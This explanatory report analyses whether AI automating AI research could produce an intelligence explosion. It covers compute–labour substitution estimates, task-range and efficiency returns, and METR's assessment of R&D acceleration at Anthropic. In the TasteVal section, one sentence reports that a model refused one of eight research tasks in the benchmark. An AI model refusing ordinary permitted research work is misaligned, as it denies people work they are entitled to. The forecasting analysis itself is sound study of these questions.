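Davidson quotes researchers at Epoch AI who say they know of no good estimate of σ for AI research, but point out that complementarity is common elsewhere. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated σ at 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. The Epoch AI researchers argue that the same value in AI research would stop a software-driven explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

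Davidson reconstructs the argument with a CES function in which compute and labour start with equal output elasticities. The table shows the speed of progress relative to today when labour grows but compute does not, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 100,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
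| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 rather doubtful. An unlimited supply of excellent AI researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, design better ones and optimise every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment, so estimates from manufacturing probably make the bottleneck look worse than it is. Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that differences within this range hardly matter until labour has grown about a hundred-thousandfold. The second conclusion seems to understate the differences, since the table already has a threefold gap at a thousandfold increase in labour.

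The ceiling also depends on assuming equal elasticities. If compute's elasticity today is two thirds, in line with Ho and Whitfill's spending share, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to 7.6, which is below what Davidson considers plausible. With a two-thirds share, a ceiling of at least 30 requires σ to be about 0.89 or higher.

Some of Davidson's other replies give reasons to distrust any σ borrowed from the wider economy. The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, and nobody has tested the CES function over many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one.

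Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over long periods, perhaps because companies redesign their work around whatever has become plentiful. Factories take years or decades to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks. A single route to progress that uses little compute, such as better tools around existing models, would be enough to avoid the bottleneck, but only if that route allowed enough progress by itself.

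### Four companies and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, for AI companies instead of factories. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and estimated how the ratio of experiment compute to staff changed with their relative price. When they measured compute in raw operations, σ was 2.58, so compute and labour were strong substitutes.

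They then counted near-frontier experiments instead, dividing experiment compute by training compute, on the assumption that useful experiments have to grow with the company's models. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

A single definition can reverse the answer, as a hypothetical company illustrates. Its training compute and experiment compute both grow tenfold and its staff doubles, while the price of compute halves and pay stays the same.

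Measured in raw operations, compute now costs half as much, and the company uses five times as much of it per employee. This strong response to the price implies a σ of ln 5/ln 2, or 2.3. But a near-frontier experiment now takes ten times as many operations, so at half the price per operation it costs five times as much. The company has twice the staff but runs the same number of these experiments, so the number per employee has halved. This weak response to a fivefold price rise implies a σ of ln 2/ln 5, or 0.43.

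Both calculations use the same company accounts, which show that spending on compute has risen relative to pay. Compute looks like a substitute for labour if it became cheaper and the company still devoted more of its budget to it, but experiments look like a complement if they became more expensive and the company paid the higher price.

The data are not good enough to choose between the two definitions, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experiment compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio were different but constant, the estimates of σ would not change. If it varied over time, both estimates could be wrong. For example, if experiment compute grew more slowly than training compute, the raw version overstates the growth of compute per employee and therefore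 overstates σ.

The problem is worse for near-frontier experiments. Assuming a constant ratio gives each company the same number of them every year, so any change in experiments per employee comes from headcount. The ratio of one third may also be far off. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies a ratio of up to nine to one, although some of the gap may come from classifying the same spending differently.

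Whitfill and Wu see one reason to doubt the raw version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ, yet it changed σ completely. But they calculated experiment compute from training compute, so any error in the training figures enters both sides of the equation. This alone can pull the estimate towards zero, even if the raw version is right.

Neither number is precise. When Whitfill and Wu simulated errors in their data, the standard error of the near-frontier estimate was 0.42. A 95% range therefore reaches about 0.7, the manufacturing value, which would allow nearly sixfold faster progress if the starting elasticities were equal. The raw estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though its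 margin of error includes 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

### Whether experiments have to be large

The choice of definition also changes the conditions for an explosion. Davidson argues that researchers need experiments, not compute as such, and that doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The chips can also run twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs to F then grow in proportion to A, so F does too, whatever the value of σ. Growth explodes if φ + λ is above 1, even if compute and labour are strong complements.

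This escape does not work if useful experiments must use a fixed fraction of the compute in the largest training run. With fixed hardware, a company can run the same number of such experiments however good its algorithms become, so an explosion with σ below 1 again requires φ to exceed 1. The size of a useful experiment therefore matters at least as much as σ.

Davidson gives two reasons to think that experiments can stay small. First, researchers may learn to predict large-scale results from ever smaller trials. Second, if near-frontier experiments were essential, progress should already have slowed. The largest training runs have recently grown about fivefold a year and the world's supply of AI compute about threefold, so the number of frontier-size runs that the supply could support has been falling by about 40% a year, but algorithms have kept improving.

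But the world total may be the wrong figure. A commenter on Davidson's post points out that a company spending $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of full size with half its training compute. Davidson suspects that training runs have also grown faster than individual companies' total compute, but isn't sure. The number of researchers was growing too, which could have partly made up for any loss of experiments if σ is 0.7, but not if it is near zero. Steady progress is therefore evidence against fixed proportions, but not against milder complementarity.

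Past discoveries offer another check. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, divides algorithmic advances into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. Josephson's team tested several on a small language model with 165 million parameters. Together, three advances that help at any scale cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale but by little or nothing at small scale. Josephson estimates that advances that help only with a lot of compute account for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

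This is a serious problem for the idea that AI researchers could make the big discoveries on small models. But nearly all the scale-dependent advances the team found were the transformer and its derivatives, so the 99% comes largely from one invention. The team also measured only how well models predict text and left out reinforcement learning, which has since become much more important.

Josephson replies to Davidson that even small experiments at leading companies now use a lot of compute. A trial on a few hundred H100 chips is far smaller than a full training run, but it may be large enough to reveal an advance that only works at scale. That would explain why progress continued with fewer frontier-size runs. It would also mean that leading companies need plenty of compute, though much less than the strictest near-frontier view implies.

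As further evidence that scale matters, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that training algorithms have improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest ones. Cunningham and colleagues add that this difference could result from where people looked. While compute was growing quickly, companies had every reason to search for methods that suit large models. If compute stopped growing, they would search for methods that suit the chips they had, and nobody knows how many such methods there are.

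### The researchers with an abacus

Other critics object to the CES function itself. A commenter on Davidson's post imagines AI companies with all their present staff but no compute except one person with an abacus. If a forecaster in that world assumed that compute and labour were balanced and took σ from manufacturing, the CES function would imply that even modern chips could make AI progress only a few times faster. That conclusion is absurd, and the commenter suspects that today's forecasts about unlimited labour are just as unreliable.

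Davidson replies that nobody in the abacus world would think the inputs were balanced. Researchers there would be nearly worthless and any computer would be priceless, whereas real companies today pay a great deal for both. This answers the thought experiment well, but the commenter's historical argument is harder to dismiss. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, while research labour has grown by three or four. With a low σ, compute should have become so abundant that more of it hardly helped and companies spent a shrinking share of their budgets on it, but more compute kept helping and its share of budgets grew.

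Another commenter replies that the price of compute also fell by orders of magnitude relative to pay, so compute was bound to grow faster than the number of researchers. The falling price explains the growth in compute per researcher, but not compute's larger share of budgets. Davidson accepts that the history makes a low σ for raw compute less likely. The history is much weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments, whose number may have barely changed, so the argument again depends on how large experiments have to be.

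The commenter who proposed the abacus also gives an example that applies to both definitions: a company with OpenAI's chips whose staff think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. This company would probably progress much more slowly, perhaps by a factor of ten. It would then be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better and faster thinking ran out exactly at the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson calls this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though it rests on intuition about a hypothetical company.

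A sceptic could instead give up the symmetry of the CES function. In an alternative that the same commenter considers somewhat plausible, more compute always speeds up progress, and labour multiplies the benefit of compute, but only up to a limit. If the limit were ten times today's multiplier, even perfect researchers could speed up progress only tenfold with the same compute. This form fits the history better than a low σ does, but it has the odd implication that extra labour would eventually be worth nothing if compute and labour kept growing together.

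Time is another limit that the equation leaves out. If each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the previous one, a company can run only twelve rounds a year, however many chips and researchers it has. Ho and Whitfill note that the standard equation would allow unlimited progress in five minutes with unlimited researchers.

### Better judgement as a substitute for chips

In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert attempts, which is more direct evidence that better thinking can save compute. Jaffe and Sherburn compare two attempts by taking the weaker one's final score and measuring how much chip time the stronger one needed to reach it. If an expert finishes at a certain score after 40 hours of chip time and the model gets there after 20, the model is twice as efficient. A direct comparison with the experts doesn't measure how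 far a model goes beyond their score. To reduce this problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert the results into multiples of the experts' efficiency.

The 24 experts were a serious comparison group. Some had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia, and each was paid to study the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours before starting. But "best" means the best of only a few attempts at each task, and a company's top specialist might have done better. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven gives almost the same result, 2.25.

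In the idea-production equation, a researcher with this judgement multiplies effective K by 2.3. If σ = 1 and compute's elasticity is two thirds, research effort rises by 74% with no new chips. A one-off gain like this would not start an explosion. But if judgement keeps improving along with algorithms, the compute side of F also keeps growing, which raises the ceiling.

Jaffe and Sherburn add this effect to Cunningham and colleagues' model of AI progress. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, the recent trend in judgement is enough to produce self-sustaining acceleration across most of the plausible range of one uncertain parameter. If a third of the money still goes to people, there is no self-sustaining acceleration once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget was much closer to the second case. How far automation has to go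 is a separate question. The calculation also assumes that judgement improves as quickly in large-scale research as on TasteVal's tasks.

Part of the saving may come from researchers skipping experiments whose outcomes they can predict. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model closed half the gap between repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

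The models still had clear weaknesses. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. None of 540 final submissions from the models contained a component new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent one.

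Jaffe and Sherburn used the same coding agent throughout so that differences in programming skill would not affect the results. This could have held the models back, because they never saw the code. But when Claude Opus 4.8 both directed the experiments and wrote the code, its efficiency was about the same as when it only directed them (0.80 and 0.84 times the experts'). Separating the two jobs therefore seems to have done little harm, though the researchers checked only one model.

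The clean scoring probably matters more. Each task had a score that the researcher could check within minutes, while people who work on large models often have to invent their own measure of success. On four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The second comparison is also unfair to the model, because the experts could see their scores. TasteVal also doesn't test whether a researcher can pick a problem worth solving.

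TasteVal's most important limitation is scale, because a method only had to work on a single chip. If Josephson is right that the largest advances appear only with far more compute, a researcher could be excellent at small experiments and still have to wait for chips to test the most important ideas. TasteVal is good evidence that small-scale research doesn't require judgement and compute in fixed proportions, but it doesn't show whether near-frontier experiments are necessary.

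Ho and Whitfill want companies to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies have enough chips for the largest of these runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

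Their answers could show which input binds today, but would be of little use for estimating σ. With equal starting elasticities, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and no manager can guess accurately enough to distinguish the two. The difference becomes large only with many times more researchers, and no manager has ever run such a team.

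## Range of tasks against efficiency in automated research

The dispute over experiment compute usually starts from an AI that can fully replace a researcher. Until companies have one, AI will do some research tasks and people will do the rest. Until then, better AI can speed up research by taking over more tasks, or by doing more work per chip on the tasks it already does. Tadepalli models these two effects separately and asks whether they could keep AI progress accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers.

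Most earlier models merge range of tasks and efficiency into one measure of AI quality, which implies that enough copies of a weak AI can match a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. By the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

### Why neither improvement is enough alone

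In the model, research consists of many complementary tasks. AI can do a share α (alpha) of them, and only people can do the rest. L is the number of human researchers. X is the work AI can supply, counted in researchers. It equals the available inference compute times its efficiency, meaning the work that one unit of compute does on an automated task. As long as people are most useful on the tasks AI can't do, research output is

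R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Nobody has estimated it, so Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation. The table shows research output with σ at 0.61 and human labour at 1.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Output with AI labour of 10 | Output with AI labour of 1,000 | Ceiling as AI labour grows |
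|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises output from 4.3 to 5.8, because people still have to do the other half. Output cannot exceed L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)). This limit is higher than the one in Jones and Tonetti's software calculation because researchers move to the remaining tasks when AI takes over their old ones.

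Automating more tasks also stops helping after a point. With AI labour of 10, going from 90% of tasks to 99% adds nothing, because the same ten researchers' worth of work has to cover more tasks. Output cannot exceed the total supply of labour, L + X.

In their survey *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and an AI needs roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of research. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error, while leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models, and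 it includes computing power that now mostly serves other purposes. Even so, the column with AI labour of 1,000 is plausible.

At that level, human labour has the higher output elasticity until AI can do about 94% of research tasks, after which inference compute becomes the bottleneck. With a tenth as much AI labour, the switch would come at 86%. So the range of tasks AI can do can limit research today, even if efficiency determines whether progress keeps accelerating later.

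### The two returns

In Tadepalli's model, as in Whitfill and Wu's, research output raises the level of AI technology, and ideas get harder to find as that level rises. Each 1% rise in technology increases efficiency by a fixed percentage and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by another fixed percentage. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improvements outpace the growing difficulty of research.

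The level of technology has no natural unit, but it cancels out when efficiency and the range of tasks are compared with the growth of research labour over the same period. This gives two returns that depend on measurable quantities:

r_E = g_ν/g_R

r_C = k × s × g_h/((1 − σ) × g_R)

The efficiency return, r_E, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The range return, r_C, is the number of times the ceiling in the table above doubles for the same increase in research. The C stands for capability, Tadepalli's term for the share of tasks AI can do. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, and the smaller one determines long-run growth.

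| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν | Growth of efficiency on a fixed task | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| g_R | Growth of research labour | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| g_h | Growth of AI time horizons | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| s | Share of time-horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| k | How quickly the amount of work falls off in longer tasks | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between research tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

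The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 0.92 is 2.5-fold growth a year (e^0.92), and 0.86 is 2.4-fold. The baseline efficiency return is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. For the range of tasks, the numerator is 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 = 1.16 and the denominator is 0.39 × 0.86 = 0.34, which gives about 3.45.

Doubling cumulative research therefore makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to offset the rising difficulty of research. It also cuts the human share of tasks by a factor of 2.5 and raises the ceiling 11-fold.

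An efficiency return of 1.07 technically produces an explosion, but a very slow one. Even if researchers never duplicated each other's work, AI would have to become about 40,000 times as efficient before the long-run pace of progress doubled. Progress could speed up much more while AI is still taking over tasks. In the earlier table, increasing AI's share of tasks from 50% to 90% raises output 36-fold when AI labour is 1,000.

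Because efficiency has the lower return, Tadepalli suggests that a government trying to slow frontier AI could prioritise limits on efficiency over limits on capability. That makes sense for the long run, but with AI labour of 1,000 and half the tasks automated, halving efficiency would cut research output by only 1%.

### What the simulation says about efficiency

Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from distributions based on the ranges above. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. In 37%, only efficiency fell short; in 7%, only the range of tasks did; and in the remaining 7%, both did. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws.

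The rate of efficiency growth matters most to the result. No explosions occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85% of draws in the fastest fifth had one. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for knowing the other five inputs together.

Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It is the share of draws from distributions chosen to cover the published evidence, most of which describes AI development before AI did much of the research. A small change in how the evidence is combined would move it. The baseline for efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates:

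| What the estimate measures | Growth rate | Weight | r_E from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute needed for a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training compute needed for a fixed level of language modelling | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains in training efficiency that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

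With equal weights, the efficiency return would be 0.92, below the threshold. Without the lowest estimate, it would be 1.26. Tadepalli gives the first estimate the most weight because only inference efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can run, but that estimate comes from the prices of a small set of open models over a short period.

The simulation also understates how much these estimates disagree. Tadepalli set the spread by averaging the error margins of the individual estimates, which leaves out the differences between the estimates. The lowest estimate, 0.09, is so far outside the resulting range of 0.42 to 2.02 that the simulation would almost never draw it.

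Other estimates are much higher. In September 2026, Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, which would imply an efficiency return of about 3 if the entire drop came from better software. An informal analysis from December 2025, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, would imply 4.8. It leaves out proprietary models that lack good compute estimates, but one participant in the discussion argues that this omission more likely makes the estimate too low.

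With fixed compute, efficiency would improve more slowly than prices have fallen. Prices have fallen partly because hardware got cheaper, and partly because developers use extra training compute to make models that need less compute to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference compute takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep increasing its training compute this way.

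### From time horizons to a share of research

The range return, at 3.45, looks safer but depends on more assumptions. Nobody outside the AI companies has a list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how automated each one is, but it has published only totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizons.

The method ranks research tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones, and that the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k) (a Pareto tail). Each doubling of the time horizon then automates 60% of the work that people still do if k = 1.31, but only 30% if k = 0.52.

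The sharp cut-off is unrealistic because models still fail half the time on tasks as long as their time horizon. Tadepalli replies that only the growth rate matters, and that the horizons for 50% and 80% success have grown equally fast. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability, but measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short. If automated research needs that level of reliability, the growth rate of the relevant horizon is still unknown.

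A task's length is also an incomplete measure of its difficulty. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and they average 3.2 on its 16-point scale for the messiness of real work. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic scores. A model might therefore do a well-defined ten-hour task but fail at a vague two-hour one. This is consistent with Naam's evidence that time horizons inside OpenAI are growing more slowly than benchmark scores suggest.

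With the other inputs at their baselines, the range return would fall to 1 only if time horizons took 15 months to double, instead of the 131 days Tadepalli assumes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a shorter doubling time for the period since 2024: 89 days, down from 109 before METR revised its set of tasks. A doubling every 89 days would raise the range return to 5.1. But the size of that revision also shows how much the estimated trend depends on METR's choice of tasks.

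The Pareto tail is the weakest part of the estimate. Tadepalli fitted it to the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers k to 0.52 and the range return to 1.37. If σ were also 0, the return would be only 0.54. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, longer than any task in Tadepalli's fit, so the estimate provides little evidence about the research projects of weeks or months that AI has yet to take over.

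The formula also assumes that AI takes over a constant proportion of the remaining work for every 1% rise in technology. If people had to do 1% of the tasks forever, the range return would eventually fall to zero and the acceleration would end. At σ = 0.61, though, that would happen only as research output approached a ceiling of 134,000 times its level without AI. At σ = 0, the ceiling would be 100 times that level. If AI could do every task, only the efficiency condition would remain.

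### Adding experiment compute

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, and this omission matters far more than how the model treats training compute. Training compute enters only through s, the share of time-horizon growth due to software. The baseline value of s is 0.46, close to the half of overall recent AI progress that Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* attributes to software.

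Suppose labour and experiment compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, with an elasticity of two thirds for compute, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates. Counting only staff then understates how fast research input grew in the past, because compute was also growing, at a rate of about 1.3. The combined input grew at about 1.15, which Tadepalli uses as the upper end of the range for g_R.

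When hardware is fixed, only labour's one-third share still counts, so both returns must also be divided by three, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation. This gives a return of 0.92/1.15/3 = 0.27 for efficiency and 0.86 for the range of tasks. Neither condition holds, and efficiency would have to grow more than 30-fold a year to reach the threshold.

An efficiency return near 1 therefore supports an intelligence explosion only if the compute needed per experiment can keep falling, as Davidson argues, or if extra labour can replace experiments.

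### Earlier estimates of the returns to research

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson summarize the returns to AI software research in a single number, r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles. They illustrate the threshold between slowing and accelerating progress with AI systems that each write one paper a month. One AI writes two papers in two months to double efficiency the first time, and the same hardware can then run two AIs. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress accelerates. At the threshold, r = 1, each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

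Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several kinds of software, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They raised these to allow for improvements made after training and for new capabilities, each of which might double the return, and reached a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more and more computing power. Tadepalli's comparison with earlier work lists 1 to 4, but the lower range applies when hardware is fixed.

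For language models, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of the efficiency return is 1.89, well above Tadepalli's 1.07. Much of the difference can come from who counts as a researcher. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading AI companies, but these companies also draw on ideas from universities and other fields, where the number of researchers grows more slowly. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using that figure in Tadepalli's formula would raise the efficiency return to 4.4. That is probably too high, since many of those people work on unrelated problems, but it is far outside the range the simulation considered.

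Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields and get a return of about 1.4. They calculate that if AI fully automated research and nothing else limited progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They set λ, the effect of extra research effort, at 1.4, so doubling the effort more than doubles the pace of progress. If λ is at most 1, as in Tadepalli and in Whitfill and Wu, the tenfold speedup takes about two years with the same return. With Tadepalli's return of 1.07, it takes nearly eight.

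Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true return could be higher or lower. Existing estimates mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, and counting researchers doesn't account for the possibility that one much smarter AI could do what no number of mediocre ones can. Tadepalli's model similarly treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient, so it cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

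In the other direction, past software gains may have depended on growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimate of efficiency growth is the lowest in Tadepalli's average, accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits grow with scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and the remaining changes contributed a factor of only 2.6. Some of the scale-dependent changes would still help a company with fixed hardware, because today's training runs are already large, but their benefits would no longer grow through larger runs.

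A return below 1 could still allow a burst of very fast progress. In Eth and Davidson's example with r = 0.7, the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year. Training time could slow this, since a full run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Doublings every month or two would therefore have to come from shorter runs or from improvements to models that companies have already trained.

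## What measurements inside AI companies show

Most estimates of the returns to research come from years when people did nearly all of it. By autumn 2026, AI was doing enough of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI for the companies' own records to show whether progress had sped up. Progress at Anthropic had probably become about twice as fast, but how much of the speedup came from AI and how much from extra chips is disputed.

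### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff to the project, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

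METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Unreleased models are important to this result. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace.

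METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the scores, and the estimate is 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. One possible reason for this lower figure is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case 1.9 is too high. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The earlier rate may also have been unusually slow, and several of the benchmarks are now close to their maximum scores. The evidence for an acceleration is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a doubling.

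METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. So far, AI has contributed mostly by working with people. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but researchers told METR of "signs of life".

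Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still describe the kinds of evidence removed, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Even the full evidence would not have settled everything, because the people who saw it found several plausible interpretations for much of it.

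METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. This presumably means that METR expects no input to become scarce enough within a year to stop the pace from rising. Some input still binds, because one always has the highest output elasticity. The missing details that matter most for identifying it are which input came closest to becoming that scarce and how much spare capacity METR thought it had.

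### The August report and the factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold acceleration in progress, so people give the difference between slightly less than two and slightly more an importance that the data can't support. Cotra (2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

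In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right because the uncertainty is many times larger than the difference between the estimate and two.

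METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra reads the November assessment as meaning that Anthropic has now crossed it. In an amended share-offering filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models.

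### How much faster researchers would have to work

With the same chips, doubling the pace of research takes more than doubling what each researcher can do. Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa used to convert researcher uplift into an R&D speed-up, can be written with both inputs:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If experiment compute stays on its earlier path and AI makes researchers twice as productive, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double the pace through labour alone, researchers would have to become 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as productive. If experiment compute rises in proportion to their productivity, doubling productivity is enough, because the exponents on labour and compute add up to 1.

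This understates the uplift needed to double the rate that METR measured. AECI reflects a model's overall ability, which also depends on training compute. Suppose better software used to account for half of overall progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Software progress then has to triple for overall progress to double (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2). If software accounted for two thirds, software progress has to rise 2.5-fold. By Greenblatt's formula, these speed-ups require researcher uplifts of 7.4 and 5.3, respectively.

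Cotra makes a similar calculation with equal exponents for labour and compute and gets an uplift of 4 to 9. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers have to keep getting more productive to maintain the new pace. After several months, the uplift might have to be about 10, though Cotra considers that number very uncertain.

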